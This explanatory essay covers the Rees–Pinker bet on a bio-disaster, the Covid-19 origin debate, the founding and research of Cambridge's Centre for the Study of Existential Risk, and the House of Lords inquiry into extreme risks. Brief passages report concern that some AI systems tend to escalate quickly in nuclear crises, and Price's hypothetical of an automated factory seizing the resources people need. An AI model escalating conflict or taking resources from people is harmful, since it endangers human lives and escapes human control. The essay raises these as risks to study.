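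The WHO's advisory group of independent experts took the other side that June, concluding after more than three years of work that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species (WHO, 2025). But China had not supplied hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety in the city's laboratories. The WHO's director-general therefore said that all hypotheses, including a leak, had to remain open. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* reproduces part of a 2026 *Nature* article in which 23 of the group's 27 original members stood by its assessment.

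The US government has expressed much less doubt. A White House web page, *Lab Leak* (2025), is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, describes research at the Wuhan institute as "widely viewed" as the source of an accidental leak. In June 2026 the office released a May 2020 assessment by a national laboratory. According to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, the national laboratory found that the Wuhan institute had all the conditions needed for the accidental release of a modified coronavirus. Those conditions make a leak possible, which few people now deny, but they don't show that one occurred.

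The evidence outside government is just as divided. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, combined several facts, including the city of the first outbreak, the lack of a known animal host and two unusual features of the viral sequence, and calculated odds strongly in favour of a research-related origin. One of those two features is the furin cleavage site, a short stretch that helps the virus enter human cells. Ridley points out that the Wuhan scientists had been involved in a plan to insert such a site into a related bat virus. The US defence agency that received the proposal turned it down, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead.

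Pinker says Peter Miller's arguments for an animal origin also influenced him. Miller relied more on the earliest patients. *Practically-A-Book Review* describes a debate, with $100,000 at stake on each side, in which he pointed out that the first five officially confirmed cases were all vendors at one Wuhan market, and so were half of the next 40. Doctors may have found those cases because they were looking near the market, but Miller persuaded both judges. His opponent had also used Bayesian methods. The method is sound, but the answer depends on how likely each fact would be under each theory, and the two sides disagree about that for most of these facts.

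Pinker's 0.6 is within the reasonable range. Without the records that China has withheld, it is hard to justify much more confidence in either direction.

### What the bet could test

The bet was a reasonable test of one narrow claim, that a man-made biological disaster of a certain size would happen by a certain date. If everybody had agreed on the cause of the pandemic, we would have learned a good deal from the result. Suppose someone in 2017 was evenly split between two views, one giving the disaster a 14 per cent chance by the end of 2020 and the other 1 per cent. Proof of a leak would raise their confidence in the first view from 50 per cent to 93, while proof of an animal origin would lower it only to 46. If they shared Pinker's 0.6 probability of a leak, the weighted average would leave them about 75 per cent confident in the first view. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but on these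 assumptions the pandemic favours Rees's view of the risk even though Pinker won the money.

A lab leak would support only part of Rees's view, though Ridley thinks Covid-19 was exactly what Rees predicted. It would bear out his fear of error. But Rees had based his forecast on the huge number of people who would soon have dangerous skills, and a leaked virus would have come from trained virologists at a state institute. A leak would therefore provide little evidence about the weirdos he feared, and no terrorist or loner came anywhere near causing a million casualties before the deadline.

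The result has even less bearing on the survival of civilisation, since a million people was only about one in 8,000 of the world's population in 2020.

Some commentators treated the bet as a contest between two outlooks. UnHerd wrote in 2021 that a laboratory origin would be a blow to Pinker and a reason to pay more attention to people like Rees. The origin matters for judging how dangerous the research is, but not for judging Pinker's optimism. His books are about whether people live longer, safer lives, and for that purpose a death from Covid-19 counts the same wherever the virus came from. If the pandemic weakened his case for optimism, it did so in 2020, through the number of people it killed.

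On that question the two men were closer than the bet suggests. Their joint article called for tighter security and independent monitoring at laboratories that study lethal pathogens. They could point to an undisputed leak in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site in Surrey and infected cattle on nearby farms.

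## Founding a research centre at Cambridge

For nearly ten years after *Our Final Century*, Rees made his case mainly in books, articles and lectures. In 2012 he, the philosopher Huw Price and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, so that other people could work on the subject full time. Price got the idea from a conversation about artificial intelligence, although Rees was more worried about biological risks.

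### A taxi in Copenhagen

Tallinn, an Estonian, helped create the video-calling service Skype. Hebden (2015) recounts in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* that he and Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen in 2011. When Price asked what he was working on, Tallinn replied that he spent much of his time trying to make people take the dangers of AI seriously. He added that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Cancer alone kills roughly one person in four in rich countries, so he was describing a very large risk.

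Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, wrote that he had heard arguments like Tallinn's before, but never from someone with his feet so firmly on the ground in the software business. Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy and already knew Rees, so he thought he might act as a "catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn. He and Rees arranged for Tallinn to lecture at Cambridge, and when the three met there they agreed to set up a centre. This was probably the visit on 1 February 2012 advertised in *The intelligence stairway*, a notice from the university's Centre for Science and Policy. The centre had a website by June, and the university announced it in November.

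Price did not share Tallinn's pessimism, but he thought there was good reason for concern. Human intelligence, which lets people dominate the planet, evolved under tight constraints, since a brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy in a person's food. It has barely changed for thousands of years. Machines don't have those constraints, so they may come to do what brains do much faster and better. When people objected that a computer can't really think, Price replied that we should ask what it can do. An automated furniture factory, for example, would be dangerous if it took over the resources people need to live, whether or not it could think.

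The argument makes it plausible that machines will surpass us, but it doesn't show when this will happen or that it will go badly. Price himself stressed the uncertainty, but he saw no compelling reason to be confident that humanity would fare well. His case for a research centre depended on that uncertainty, much as Rees's argument for insurance does.

### Three founders with different plans

Tallinn raised the original concern and provided the first funding. His donation paid for lectures, workshops and staff time to apply for grants, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, which the acting manager posted about nine months after the launch.

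Price did most of the work of setting up the centre's academic side. He became its academic director, and the first large grant was in his name. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which gave that grant, he called himself an "enabler" and said his job was to create the communities of researchers that the subject would need.

Rees had the greatest effect on what the centre studied. Hebden credits his influence for the early addition of synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate). With Price and Tallinn alone, the centre might well have become one for AI. Rees had also spent years pressing Cambridge to take up large policy questions. He thought the university could bring the best experts together and help governments decide which scenarios to dismiss as science fiction. He later directed the centre's second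 Templeton project and, with three colleagues, edited a textbook, *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023).

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, rather than any of its three founders, ran the centre from day to day. He came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. The institute let Ó hÉigeartaigh spend some of his time on the centre and helped write the first grant application.

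At a tenth-anniversary panel reported by CSER (2021), Tallinn recalled that the founders had wanted three different things: a centre with close links to the British government, one that would publicise the subject, and one that would do deep academic research. The centre has tried to do all three, which is a lot for a small staff on short contracts.

### Robots in the headlines

The University of Cambridge announced the centre on 25 November 2012, and most newspapers treated it as a story about killer robots. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) reported that the centre would study a robot takeover, "believe it or not". Legge's *Will machines kill mankind?* (2012) was illustrated with a violin-playing robot made by Toyota.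 Inquirer Technology's more sober *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) reported that the academics thought the question deserved serious study.

The coverage was silly, but the university had encouraged it. Its announcement began with the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would be humanity's last invention, and was mostly about AI. It only briefly mentioned biotechnology and climate change, so Rees's concerns nearly disappeared from the story, even though he was the founder best known in Britain.

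Price had expected some ridicule. Newshub's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* quotes him telling reporters that people tended to regard the subject as "flakey". He argued that this was part of the danger, because a real risk might go unstudied only out of embarrassment. The founders therefore recruited advisers who would be hard to dismiss as cranks, including Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the geneticist George Church. Price told Hebden that they had chosen very well-respected people for this reason.

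Famous advisers made the subject respectable, but their support did not guarantee good research. Lalitha Sundaram, a biologist and early researcher at the centre, remembered magazine articles about "supermen" saving the world that bore little relation to the work. She had worried that outsiders would see the centre as doom-mongering, or as a vanity project that gave Rees another way to publish books. By 2021 she thought the field had become much more serious.

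### Where the money came from

The founders announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding. In January 2013 they applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Rees, Price, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta as its leaders. The bid got through two rounds, and the acting manager hoped to hire a full research team by spring 2014 if it won. In spring 2015 the centre was still a network of people with no research team, and its first three postdoctoral researchers were due that summer. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people wrongly assumed a university would simply fund a centre with famous names attached.

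The first large grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which is better known for funding work on science and religion. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records an award of $2,744,668 for the three years from October 2015. The grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers, whose subjects included responsible innovation, how to spot new risks early, and how AI systems should make decisions. Other funders then paid for specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh said conventional funders rarely supported work that crossed so many disciplines.

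The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million over ten years for a centre devoted to AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016 with Price as its head. That was about £1 million a year, compared with roughly £600,000 a year from the Templeton grant at the exchange rate of the time. Hawking spoke at the opening, and the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* takes its title from his prediction about powerful AI. The new centre studied the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Price explained the difference by saying that we want a self-driving car to take us safely from A to B, but with AI we don't yet know where B is.

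Later grants came from several funders. The Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) lists £668,145 towards salaries over five years, or about £134,000 a year. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes a second project, which Rees directed from December 2019 to November 2022. By June 2022 the centre had also received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, recommended a grant of $1 million.

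Much of this support came from organisations tied to Tallinn, who was the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He also invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody has shown that his money affected the centre's findings, but an institution that studies the dangers of AI would be in a stronger position if its donors had no stake in the industry.

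### Three pieces of research

The centre's best-known work on AI is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors from several universities, companies and campaign groups. Shahar Avin of CSER and Miles Brundage of the Oxford institute led it. The group began with a two-day workshop in 2017 and asked what criminals, terrorists and governments might do within about five years with AI that already existed or soon would. They left out accidents and superintelligence. For each kind of attack, they considered whether AI would make it cheaper, make a new version possible or change who could carry it out.

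Fraudulent emails show how this worked. A criminal can send the same crude message to a million people, which rarely works, or research one person and write something convincing, which takes time. This trade-off limits the damage, and the group expected AI to remove it by writing personal messages in bulk. In an experiment published in 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to about 100 volunteers. The share who clicked on a link was 54 per cent for messages that an AI system had researched and written by itself, the same as for messages by human experts, and 12 per cent for ordinary spam. The forecast was about right, though perhaps a year or so early.

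The report's advice has held up less well. It recommended that researchers think about misuse before publishing and consider sharing some results only with trusted people. In 2019 OpenAI, which had contributed to the report, at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. Other organisations soon built comparable models, so the delay gained a few months at most.

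A second project applied horizon scanning, a method Cambridge ecologists had developed for environmental threats, to biology. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gathered about 30 European and American specialists, who proposed 70 developments in biological engineering that might matter. The specialists scored each one, discussed the results and scored them again, a process meant to let people learn from one another without deferring to the most outspoken. They narrowed the list to 20 issues, grouped by how soon each would become important.

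The list, published in 2017, included gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population, and the use of modified microbes to make illegal drugs. It also included technology for developing vaccines quickly in a pandemic. The group thought this was more than ten years away, but the first Covid-19 vaccines based on such technology reached the public about three years later. The group had identified an important development but badly misjudged its timing, perhaps because nobody can foresee how fast a field will move once governments fund it heavily.

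The centre also hosted debates about biology. Its first monthly seminar, in 2015, was on the bird flu experiments that Rees often cites. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried an expected loss of at least 2,000 lives, because an escape was unlikely but could kill more than a billion people. He told Hebden that the work would be too dangerous even if his estimate was 1,000 times too high, which would still leave two expected deaths a year. Derek Smith, who had worked on one of the experiments, replied that without them nobody could tell whether a natural pandemic was close enough to justify spending millions on precautions. Smith offered this as a possible benefit to weigh against Lipsitch's figure, but didn't quantify it.

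The third example is *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp of CSER and ten colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) singles it out among the centre's 24 publications of 2022. Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists had neglected warming of 3°C or more. They compared maps of future heat with population projections and found that about 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature of 29°C or higher, a number that would reach two billion by 2070 in a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth. They also wanted researchers to study how heat, hunger and war might make one another worse.

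Matthew Burgess and two colleagues objected that the scenario had become implausible, because emissions were not growing that fast. Kemp and colleagues replied that risk analysis has to include bad cases that probably won't happen. Rees had made a similar point at the anniversary panel, where he said that extreme climate outcomes might be less than 5 per cent likely but 20 times worse. On those figures, their expected loss is up to

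0.05 × 20 = 1,

or as much as that of the outcome everyone plans for. Burgess's objection still matters, because at a probability of 0.5 per cent the extreme cases would add only a tenth as much.

### The centre in 2026

After ten years the centre still had no secure place in the university. The Future of Life Institute funded a five-year post as director, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. By late 2024 he was leaving for Columbia University. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)*, the advertisement for his successor, offered an initial term of one year, and the post could become permanent only if the centre's new master's degree succeeded.

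S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became the centre's director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. The centre is now part of that institute, which belongs to the university. The master's degree in global risk and resilience began that autumn. Its first cohort had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, medicine and philosophy. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) reports that they were to graduate in July 2026 and were moving into finance, the civil service and think tanks. A doctoral programme is due to take its first students in October 2027.

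Teaching gives the university a reason to keep the centre that doesn't depend on one donor, but the arrangement is still fragile. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) advertised a post, funded for only three years, to help teach the degree.

Amadae has also moved the centre towards studying nuclear weapons, a subject Price had said was not central to its work. She and colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki wrote a free textbook and online course, which the University of Cambridge describes in *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. She worries that leaders with about 15 minutes to respond to an attack might rely on AI systems, some of which tend to escalate quickly.

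The centre has given evidence to Parliament, and some of its researchers have worked inside government agencies on arms control and online regulation. Others have joined role-playing exercises with military leaders, and Amadae told Physics Today it was "eye-opening" how easily players could be persuaded to buy more kinds of weapons. Another researcher developed an index to help large investors avoid bonds that finance fossil fuels or AI. Such work can reach people who never read academic papers, but it is very hard to tell whether it has lowered any risk.

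### Chicago and Oxford

The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, is the closest American equivalent. Its founder, Daniel Holz, is also an astrophysicist, and he thinks cosmologists are unusually well placed to see how fragile humanity is. Like CSER, XLab covers several dangers at once, because Holz believes the worst risks come from combinations such as AI and nuclear command. The Future of Life Institute is one of its funders too.

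XLab concentrates on younger students. It teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and runs a ten-week summer research fellowship, which more than 100 students have attended since 2022. Holz hopes existential risk will eventually become its own discipline, and Cambridge has made more progress towards that than XLab, which does not yet offer a degree.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was older than either and had more influence on ideas. Bostrom did much to define existential risk as a subject, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger of AI to a wide audience. The institute's main difficulty was with Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which it belonged, rather than with money. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, supported its work on biosecurity and AI governance, among other things, but in 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising funds or hiring. In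 late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, which Bostrom blamed on bureaucracy.

The institute's fate suggests that a centre of this kind needs its university's goodwill as much as it needs donors. CSER has been poorer and less original than the institute, which helped to set it up, but it has lasted longer. That may be because Price and Rees were established Cambridge professors and the centre now teaches one of the university's degrees.

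### Objections from inside the field

The most searching criticism came from researchers at the two universities. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp of CSER published "Democratising Risk". They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had shaped the field around what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the beliefs that humanity should use technology to transcend its limits, that more happy lives are always better, and that the far future matters most.

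Cremer and Kemp first objected to the definition of existential catastrophe. If it includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, we have to know what that potential is. Somebody who thinks our destiny is to settle the galaxy would count a peaceful, comfortable future spent entirely on Earth as a catastrophe, though most people wouldn't. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction and collapse separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

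They also objected that researchers tended to list hazards one by one and attach probabilities that were little more than guesses, while paying too little attention to what makes societies vulnerable. Finally, they feared that people who believe everything is at stake may support mass surveillance or emergency powers, which could themselves be dangerous. Cremer and Kemp therefore wanted the public to have much more say, for example through citizens' assemblies. In an accompanying post, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding.

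The complaint about the definition is correct, but it affects less of the work than it seems to, because a virus that killed everyone would be a disaster on almost any view of the good life. The centre was also never as uniform as the paper implies. Catherine Rhodes, who managed its research, told the Templeton interviewer that she was motivated largely by the suffering a catastrophe would cause to billions of people, even if humanity survived. Price advised against drawing a sharp line between existential risks and lesser catastrophes, because doing so would divide researchers who should be working together.

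Democracy solves some of the problems better than others. A citizens' assembly can decide how much surveillance people will put up with, but it can't estimate the likelihood of an engineered pandemic. The worry about funding is the hardest to dismiss, since so much of the money has come from a few like-minded donors. Cambridge now expects students on the master's degree to judge the field's ideas from different ethical points of view and to learn about "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices".

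Émile Torres, a philosopher who once wrote a history of the field with a CSER researcher, went further in a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon* called "Against longtermism". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and Torres argued that it could be used to excuse terrible acts. One of the targets was a calculation of Bostrom's. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save

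10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

on average. By that reckoning, a tiny change in the risk of extinction matters more than a war that kills 50 million people. Torres feared that someone with power might act on such a sum.

Longtermists usually reply that a calculation of the stakes doesn't make it permissible to kill or deceive people. Toby Ord, who worked at the Oxford institute, warned in *The Precipice* against fanaticism and against acting without integrity. This is reasonable, but it relies on people keeping to those limits when they believe that trillions of lives depend on the outcome.

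Rees is open to this criticism when he calls extinction "incomparably worse" than a disaster with survivors, but most of his case for precaution doesn't depend on the distant future.

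## The House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks

In October 2020 the House of Lords appointed a select committee to examine how the British government assesses and prepares for disasters. Rees had promoted the inquiry and was one of the committee's twelve members. The committee reported in December 2021 that the government's main list of dangers was not rigorous enough to justify officials' confidence in it. Ministers accepted much of the committee's advice but refused to create the independent watchdog that Rees and the committee wanted.

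### How the inquiry began

Rees had long called for a register of extreme risks. Since 2008 the British government has published something similar, the National Risk Register, which is the public version of a longer, classified document now called the National Security Risk Assessment. People outside government could not easily tell whether the classified version was any good.

Any peer can propose a subject for a special inquiry, in which a temporary committee studies one question, usually for about a year. When the House debated the finished report, the minister replying for the government credited Rees with the idea, calling it "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by him (Neville-Rolfe, 2023, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*).

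The committee's remit was "to consider risk assessment and risk planning in the context of disruptive national hazards". According to the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the committee never intended to hold an inquiry into Covid-19. But much of its evidence came from the pandemic, which must also have made it easier to convince people that the subject mattered.

James Arbuthnot, a Conservative, chaired the committee. The other members included two former defence secretaries, Des Browne and George Robertson, the former science minister David Willetts and the engineer Robert Mair. Between November 2020 and June 2021 they questioned 85 witnesses in 29 sessions and received 99 written submissions. They heard from three past and present government chief scientific advisers, officials from Sweden and Singapore, mountain rescue volunteers, and the novelist Robert Harris,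 who told them that every civilisation collapses.

Some of the evidence Rees helped to judge came from his own colleagues. Simon Beard gave evidence for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees had co-founded, and the centre also sent in a written submission. Other witnesses came from its sister centre for AI at Cambridge and from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Members have to declare their interests, and there is little sign that these connections distorted the result. In the report, Beard warns against "hype" about methods of studying the future and says such work should be transparent and open to challenge. The most damaging evidence came from people who had run or advised the government's system.

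### A forecast of up to 100 deaths

Arbuthnot opened the debate in January 2023 by recalling that officials had thought Britain well prepared. He said that the country had been told a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths, and that about 211,000 people had since died (House of Lords, 2023).

The figure of 100 came from the 2017 risk register, which had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for "emerging infectious diseases", a category that included new coronaviruses. Both had a likelihood rating of four out of five. The estimate for influenza was that up to half the population would have symptoms and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. The estimate for a new disease was several thousand cases and at most 100 deaths.

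The actual death toll was more than 2,000 times the forecast for a new disease but well within the range forecast for influenza. Roger Hargreaves, director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that oversees the assessment, said there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would mean influenza. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, called the focus on influenza "monomaniacal".

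In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its preparations could not cope with a severe one. The same year, Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that came up again in 2020. The government published a Biological Security Strategy in 2018, but only one of its 48 pages covered implementation. An international index nevertheless ranked Britain second in the world for health security in 2019. The House of Lords committee concluded that it would be unfair to dismiss criticism of the response to Covid-19 as hindsight.

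Another example was the eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, whose ash closed 300 airports in 12 countries in April 2010. Neither the 2008 register nor the one published in March 2010 mentioned volcanoes. Icelandic volcanoes erupt often, but John Beddington, the chief scientific adviser at the time, said nobody had thought about the risk from them. This fits Rees's maxim that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable. Later registers did include volcanic eruptions, but mainly Icelandic ones, so officials had prepared chiefly for a repeat of the 2010 eruption.

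### How the risk matrix works

Each government department looks for dangers in its own area and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one. This is a judgement somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. Experts and officials review the scenario, and the department scores its likelihood and its impact, each from one to five. The 2019 assessment covered about 130 risks.

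Each extra point means a tenfold increase. If a scenario scores L for likelihood and I for impact, its expected loss is therefore roughly proportional to

10^L × 10^I = 10^(L+I)

A rare disaster that scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact has about the same expected loss as a common nuisance that scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact. The matrix is a crude version of the calculation behind Rees's argument for insurance. It is a reasonable way to compare floods with heatwaves, but it works much less well for the dangers that worry Rees most.

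The choice of scenario is part of the problem, because if harm has a fat tail, a scenario milder than the worst case leaves out the outcomes that matter most. The scale also stops at five, so the matrix gives the end of civilisation the same score as a disaster that only just reaches the top threshold.

Averaging can also hide a catastrophe. Officials scored impact separately for human welfare, the economy, essential services, the environment, public behaviour, security and international relations. Beddington objected that the average of these scores is not meaningful. Suppose one disaster scores 5 for human welfare and 2 on the other six measures. Its average is about 2.4, lower than that of a disaster that scores 3 on everything.

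The likelihood scores are often little better than guesses. Where there are no statistics, as with most deliberate attacks, the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is a whole point on a five-point scale. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, warned that officials estimate the likelihood of attacks and accidents in different ways, which could skew plans and budgets.

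### Two years is too short

The assessment asked how likely each disaster was within the next two years. Hargreaves defended the two-year period, arguing that officials can say more about the near future and that uncertainty grows over longer periods. But Vallance said, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

A comparison with invented numbers shows why. One danger has a constant 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each year. Another starts with the same chance, but it doubles every four years, as the risk of an engineered pandemic might if the technology kept getting cheaper.

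| Chance of at least one disaster within | Steady danger | Rising danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 15 years | 1.5% | 6% |
| 20 years | 2% | 15% |

The two dangers get the same score when assessed over two years, but over 20 years the rising one is nearly eight times as likely to cause a disaster. Extending the assessment period from two years to five barely helps, because the difference is still small by then.

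A precaution can take ten years to put in place, so a department that waits until a danger scores highly over a two-year horizon will start too late, even though Hargreaves was right that nobody can say much about the hazard in year 20. A group at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, told the committee that how quickly a risk can change from unlikely to likely was a "significant blind spot".

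The assessment also treated disasters mostly one at a time. Jim Hall, a professor of climate and environmental risks at Oxford, described tests on a model of the electricity system in which 40 per cent of the failures spread to other services. He also said that only 15 per cent of homes are at risk of flooding, but 60 per cent depend on infrastructure that could flood. Rees had been warning about such cascades for years, and these figures supported his argument better than his usual examples did.

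### Secrecy and scrutiny

Few outsiders could have pointed out these faults, because the full assessment is classified. Nine expert groups checked parts of it, but their membership was hard to discover. One partnership of public bodies couldn't fully review natural hazards because some of its agencies lacked security clearance. Hargreaves admitted that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round".

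In June 2021 the committee got permission to read the less secret of the two versions. It decided that much of the material should be public.

There is a good case for some secrecy, because someone planning to release a virus could read the government's plans if they were published. David Blagden, who lectures on international security at Exeter, accepted this case for deliberate attacks but not for accidents and natural disasters. Rees fears such attackers more than storms, so greater openness would help least with the dangers that worry him most. But outside critics can still examine a classified assessment if the government gives more of them clearance.

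Nobody inside government had the power to check whether plans existed. Each department was responsible for the risks assigned to it, and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat could encourage departments but not audit them. Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, said that the education department had no specific policy for a pandemic. The House of Lords report also blamed Parliament for being too passive.

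### Preparing without a forecast

The committee's main answer was to rely less on prediction and to build "generalised resilience". Different disasters often have similar consequences, such as power cuts, empty shops and full hospitals, so a country that can manage these doesn't need to predict which disaster will come next.

A severe solar storm, for example, could damage electricity grids and put satellite navigation out of action, and nobody can prevent it. Britain would probably get about 12 hours' notice, but would learn how badly the storm would affect the Earth only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived. The last truly extreme one was in 1859. Spare transformers and backup communications would help in both a solar storm and a cyber-attack.

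The approach suits disasters that leave most of society intact. It is less useful against an engineered virus that could kill much of the population, where preventing the release would be much better. The committee partly allowed for this by asking for a short list of very high-consequence risks that need specialised plans.

The inquiry's definition of an extreme risk was much broader than Rees's usual subject. It covered any event that would cause widespread damage and stop the government from achieving its strategic objectives, even if the damage was regional. The report therefore discusses a damaged reservoir dam in Derbyshire as well as pandemics. It also has a section on "bioterror and bio-error", both terms Rees uses. Its example of bio-error is a 1971 leak of smallpox from a Soviet weapons laboratory.

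The committee criticised the Treasury's discount rate for favouring short-term gains, a complaint Rees had often made. But the rate can't be the main problem for sudden disasters. If a precaution prevents £1 billion of expected loss a year for 20 years, the total benefit is £20 billion without discounting and about £14 billion at the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5 per cent. A reduction of less than a third will rarely stop a good precaution from being worthwhile.

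The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman gave a better explanation. Any particular disaster will probably not happen under the present government, so ministers who prepare for it can expect no reward and may be accused of waste. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a government that ignores it has a 95 per cent chance of completing a five-year term before it happens.

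### What the government accepted and refused

The committee's most ambitious proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, independent of any department and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would set standards, audit departments and report every year. Letwin had argued for such a body, saying that only constant public pressure would keep ministers interested.

The government responded with a Resilience Framework in December 2022. Neville-Rolfe told the House the next month that the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations "in whole or in part". That count was generous, because the parts the government left out included the office. The final column of the table covers *Are we ready?* (2026), the report of a new Lords committee on national resilience.

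| Recommendation in 2021 | Government's answer by January 2023 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent office under a Chief Risk Officer | Refused, but appointed a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office | Still no independent office |
| Assess risks over five years, and the slowest, rarest and most serious over 15 as well | Accepted a focus on five years, with no promise to go further | The 2023 register used five years for accidents and natural hazards but still two for deliberate attacks |
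| Publish the assessment except where national security forbids it | Promised more detail in the public register | Fuller registers in 2023 and 2025, but peers still found the government too guarded |
| Yearly debate and a new joint committee of both Houses | Promised an annual statement, refused the committee | Ministers gave the first statement in December 2023 |
| Spending target for resilience | Set no target and left investment to departments | Peers were still asking for sustainable funding for local planning |
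| Ministerial subcommittee on resilience | Accepted | Ministers set it up |
| New Biological Security Strategy with a plan for carrying it out | Promised an updated strategy | Published in June 2023 |
| More training and exercises | Accepted | A UK Resilience Academy and a large pandemic exercise in 2025 |

The five-year change only partly addresses Rees's concerns, because deliberate threats were still assessed over two years in the 2023 register. Engineered pandemics and cyber-attacks, which he thinks are becoming more likely every year, are largely deliberate. Officials treat these threats differently because an enemy's intentions can change quickly. But Rees was worried about the tools available to attackers, which change more predictably.

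One of the committee's smaller recommendations was to rename the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. In 2022 the government replaced it with two units, one for planning and one for crises. Yet the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) shows Hargreaves appearing before peers that July as director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the title he had held when the first inquiry began.

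### What Rees still wanted in 2023

Rees welcomed the framework in the January debate. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, Rees (2023) said it could bring real progress if the new head of resilience was determined enough and the Chancellor provided the money, which he thought was "probably quite modest". He repeated his warnings about engineered viruses, cyber-attacks, failing infrastructure and accidental nuclear war, and said that after Covid-19 nobody could dismiss them as "flaky doom-mongering".

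His main complaints about the register were that it was too secret, that it drew on too few outside experts, and that its likelihoods covered only two years. He wanted the government to plan "maybe 20 years ahead", longer than the 15 years his own committee had proposed. He also asked for a Cabinet-level minister responsible only for resilience, and hoped the opposition would promise one in its manifesto. Labour won the July 2024 election, but the new Lords committee was still asking for such a minister more than two years later.

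Above all, Rees wanted the independent institute that the government had refused, and he wanted its existence and powers set out in law. His models were the Climate Change Committee, which advises on emissions and climate adaptation, and the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts independently of ministers. The institute would tell Parliament whether ministers' claims about resilience were true. Neville-Rolfe replied that the existing system of committees was the most effective way to hold departments to account.

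That is a weak answer, because the committees she was defending had failed to notice how poor the pandemic plans were. But the Climate Change Committee, Rees's favourite model, has also had mixed results. In 2021 it found that Britain's efforts to adapt to climate change had not kept pace with the danger, although the country had the resources to do better. An independent institute cannot always end the neglect it publicises, but one would still have been useful before 2020, when even the failures that officials had found in their own exercises received little attention.

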